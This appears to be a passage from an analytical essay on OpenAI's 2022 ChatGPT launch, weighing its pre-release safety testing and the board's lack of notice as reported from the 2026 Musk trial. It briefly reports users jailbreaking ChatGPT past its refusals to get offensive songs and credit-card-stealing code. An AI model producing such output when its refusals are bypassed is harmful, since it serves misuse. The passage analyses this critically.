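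Kim told The Verge that nobody had tested the system for security vulnerabilities when the two-week sprint to the launch began, so the team spent much of the sprint on red teaming. As far as the accounts show, the earlier trials with friends and other testers measured whether people liked and used the product and did not test for misuse. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been bringing in outsiders to red-team GPT-4. 80,000 Hours later broadcast an account of that work by one of them, the podcast host Nathan Labenz.

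More time would have helped, but it would not have produced a clear pass or fail. Toner, the OpenAI director who co-wrote the CSET paper, said in a deposition that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test their safety (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). OpenAI's checks could show that ChatGPT was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not how often it would cause harm once the public was using it.

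### The argument from GPT-3.5

OpenAI's case for the release depended less on these tests than on experience with the older model. Agarwal and Schulman set it out in their interviews with Heaven, and it comes to this:

1. GPT-3.5 had been in public use for months, and OpenAI regarded it as "already safe enough".
2. ChatGPT behaved no worse. Testers did get unwanted answers from it, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave, and its training had taught it to refuse many requests.
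3. Releasing ChatGPT would therefore add little risk.

The first premise is true, but the people using GPT-3.5 were mainly software developers and the customers of whatever they built. A quiet year with those users is weak evidence about what would happen with everyone else. Small tests can also miss rare faults. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, 300 testers holding ten conversations each would probably never see it happen. At five million conversations a day, roughly the number of daily visits that Roose's sources gave for early 2023, it would happen about 50 times a day.

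The second premise has better support, since several people who built ChatGPT agreed on it and the additional training was designed to make it true. But it still rests on evaluations that Schulman called limited. The chat format also gave users more chances to get around a refusal by rephrasing the request, and OpenAI listed sensitivity to small changes in wording among the model's known limitations.

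Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The total harm from a chatbot depends on how many conversations people have with it, what share of those go wrong, and how bad the results are. OpenAI's premises were about the share that go wrong. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers half as often as GPT-3.5 but people used it a hundred times as much, the number of harmful answers would rise fiftyfold. (The good answers would multiply too, so this is not in itself a reason to keep a model private.)

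A free web page was likely to change who used the model and what they used it for. It let in people who could not write code and did not know that language models invent facts. Turley told The Verge in 2024 that early adopters had been comfortable with ChatGPT's limitations and knew to check its answers, but that most people are not engineers and "shouldn't have to be". People's purposes changed as well. Agarwal pointed out to Heaven that a search engine must meet a very different standard from a "playful chatbot", and each user of an open chat page decides whether to use it as a search engine or as a playful chatbot.

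Agarwal's conclusion about the risk of a research preview was reasonable for the audience OpenAI expected. Hardly anyone at the company expected more than 100,000 users, and most of those would probably have been enthusiasts. But the conclusion depended on that forecast, and OpenAI did nothing to keep the audience to that size. It could have capped the number of accounts or opened the site to one group at a time. Instead, anyone could sign up, and the main limit on use was that the servers kept failing.

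Agarwal came close to conceding the point in March 2023, when she said ChatGPT's popularity had made many problems that the team already knew about "really bubble up and become critical".

### What users found

Users soon found ways around the refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. Heaven mentions users getting ChatGPT to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. ChatGPT was also criticized for bias and false answers, and The Verge reported two years later that people were citing its made-up information in court filings. Many schools banned it almost immediately, fearing cheating.

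The builders replied that little of this had surprised them. Leike said the team had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible. Agarwal said OpenAI had not completely missed the problem, since users needed "convoluted methods" to make the model say something bad. But in the same interview she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals. The second remark deserves more weight, because she had no reason to make her own product sound weaker than it was. Knowing about the fault defends OpenAI only against the charge of ignorance, because the company still chose to release the system with it.

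Cheating is a harder case for OpenAI's argument than jailbreaking. A pupil who hands in an essay by ChatGPT has usually got what the model is meant to produce, which is fluent and harmless writing. Red teamers looking for bad answers would have had no reason to flag it, and a comparison with GPT-3.5 would have shown nothing wrong, because GPT-3.5 could write essays too. But now any pupil with a web browser could get one free. Someone who asked who would use ChatGPT, and what for, could have foreseen the cheating without testing the model.

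Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and that OpenAI could have made better choices when it collected the training data. This supports the builders' more general defence that real use reveals problems that testing does not find. Leike said it was very hard to foresee a system's real safety problems before people used it, so OpenAI put much of its effort into monitoring how people used it and responding. In the weeks after the launch, the team reviewed the worst examples it could find. It also began adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes prompts meant to make another misbehave, and the developers add the successful attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

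The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Safeguarding AI* (2024) that companies should test AI mainly in the laboratory and release a system only after proving it safe and effective for its intended use. In *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the center also objected to testing "in the wild" and quoted a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, who defended it: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab."

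The center's rule suits a drug or a car better than a general chatbot, which has no single intended use to test it for. Yet OpenAI could have learned some of what public use revealed without releasing ChatGPT. At any time in 2022, for instance, it could have measured how often ChatGPT invented facts. Public use was much better at showing what people wanted to do with it.

OpenAI could also have taken a middle course and released ChatGPT in stages, as it had with GPT-2, an earlier language model. It released GPT-2 over several months in 2019, beginning with the smaller versions. In 2025 the company attributed that caution to a mistaken belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). The dispute is relevant here because OpenAI described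 ChatGPT, too, as a step in "iterative deployment". That was true across its series of models, since OpenAI learned something from each that it could apply to the next. But after the private trials, it opened the ChatGPT site to everybody on the same day rather than in stages.

### Staff who had doubts, and staff who did not know

Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic that some employees were uneasy about rushing out an unfinished product. They also wrote that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realize the launch had happened (quoted in Willison, 2023).

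This is hard to reconcile with Leike's memory of everybody at OpenAI trying to break the model. He can't have meant it literally. Perhaps he meant everyone on the project, or perhaps some people spent an afternoon trying to break a prototype without learning when the company would release it. The passage also doesn't show that OpenAI left safety staff out altogether. Leike led the alignment team and Agarwal worked on policy, and OpenAI thanked both of them in the launch post.

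The gap was more serious because OpenAI expected to find the real problems after release, so the people who deal with abuse needed to be ready on the first day. Hao and Warzel describe the trust-and-safety staff, who do that job, as already small. They do not establish which safety employees were unaware of the launch. Not telling them hardly mattered if they worked on long-term research, but if they would have to deal with misuse, it was a real failure of preparation, even for a trial that OpenAI expected to be small.

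Later complaints about safety at OpenAI are not evidence that staff had doubts about ChatGPT in November 2022. Hao and Warzel report that many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable in spring 2023 with how quickly the company launched GPT-4 and built it into other products. When Leike resigned in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but a year earlier he had defended the way OpenAI prepared ChatGPT.

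### What the board knew

At least some members of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI heard about ChatGPT online. Toner disclosed this on a TED podcast in May 2024, six months after she and three other directors had dismissed Altman and he had returned. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, adding that nobody had told the board in advance (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

She repeated the claim under oath. Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, and on 6 May 2026 the jury in Oakland, California, watched a video of her deposition. Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom that she said she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". The experience led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company, she said. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper,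 described her testimony as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy she alleged.

Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, testified the same day that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she had raised inside the company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) connects her remark with the period when OpenAI was preparing the release. But the directors had not heard about the release beforehand, so they must have complained afterwards, when ChatGPT was already a success or becoming one.

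Neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But they agree that the board had no notice of the launch, and Toner's account is specific and has not changed in two years. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also directors, so the complaint is really that management did not tell the directors from outside the company, who were the ones in a position to check management.

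Tasha McCauley, who also voted to dismiss Altman, might have been able to confirm it. The jury saw parts of her deposition on 7 May. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and spoke of Altman's resistance to oversight. Its report of her testimony does not mention the ChatGPT launch.

OpenAI's replies have not disputed Toner's central fact. Bret Taylor, who became board chair after the upheaval of 2023, said in 2024 that he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He and another new director, Larry Summers, then answered her and McCauley in The Economist. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that they said GPT-3.5 had been available for eight months when ChatGPT came out, that ChatGPT was only a research project,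 and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause Altman's dismissal. That finding about the events of November 2023 does not settle whether Altman should have told the directors about a launch a year earlier.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI's future on the line* (2026). Lopatto and Field (2026) wrote in their live coverage that he also said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the directors. He was speaking about his relations with the board in general, and neither remark explains why the outside directors heard nothing about ChatGPT.

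### Telling the board and asking its permission

Toner and Zilis both complained about communication. In the reported testimony, neither cited a rule requiring a board vote on new products, and boards do not normally hold one. But a chief executive who only has to inform the board of a release must still give directors a chance to ask questions before going ahead.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that a nonprofit's board usually oversees the people who manage the organization and makes sure that they serve its mission. He regarded AI safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission, and said that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was answering questions that assumed their version of events. The example about safety reviews that The Mendocino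 Voice reports from his testimony concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. His general principle is still hard to dispute, because a board needs such information to oversee an organization.

Taylor and Summers fairly answer the complaint that the board should have voted on the release. OpenAI was putting a new interface on a model it already sold, and a board that insisted on approving every such step would have been running the company. Their answer is weaker on the complaint that the board got no notice, since an email would have taken a few minutes. They also repeat the weak step in the safety argument by judging how much the release mattered from the age of the model alone.

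The long meeting that Lightcap recalled suggests that OpenAI's executives did not treat the release as routine either. The decision divided them and meant releasing ChatGPT to the public before the model the company had spent the year preparing, so it was worth mentioning to the board that was supposed to supervise them.

A warning probably would not have changed anything. The directors would have had less than two weeks' notice, and management, which believed this was a small trial of an old model, would presumably have told them so. A director might have asked what would happen if far more people used ChatGPT than expected. No record suggests that anyone with the power to delay the launch asked this.

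### The end of Musk's lawsuit

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman. Musk had accused OpenAI of improperly turning itself into a for-profit business and abandoning its charitable goals, and he sought up to $150 billion in damages for its charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had helped found OpenAI knowing it might create a for-profit subsidiary, and that he took no action until it became a successful competitor to his company xAI.

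The ChatGPT launch came up at the trial as evidence of how Altman dealt with his board. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's structure and money, so the verdict did not settle whether the chatbot had been safe to release or whether the directors should have heard about it first. His loss therefore does not weaken Toner's and Zilis's testimony on those points.
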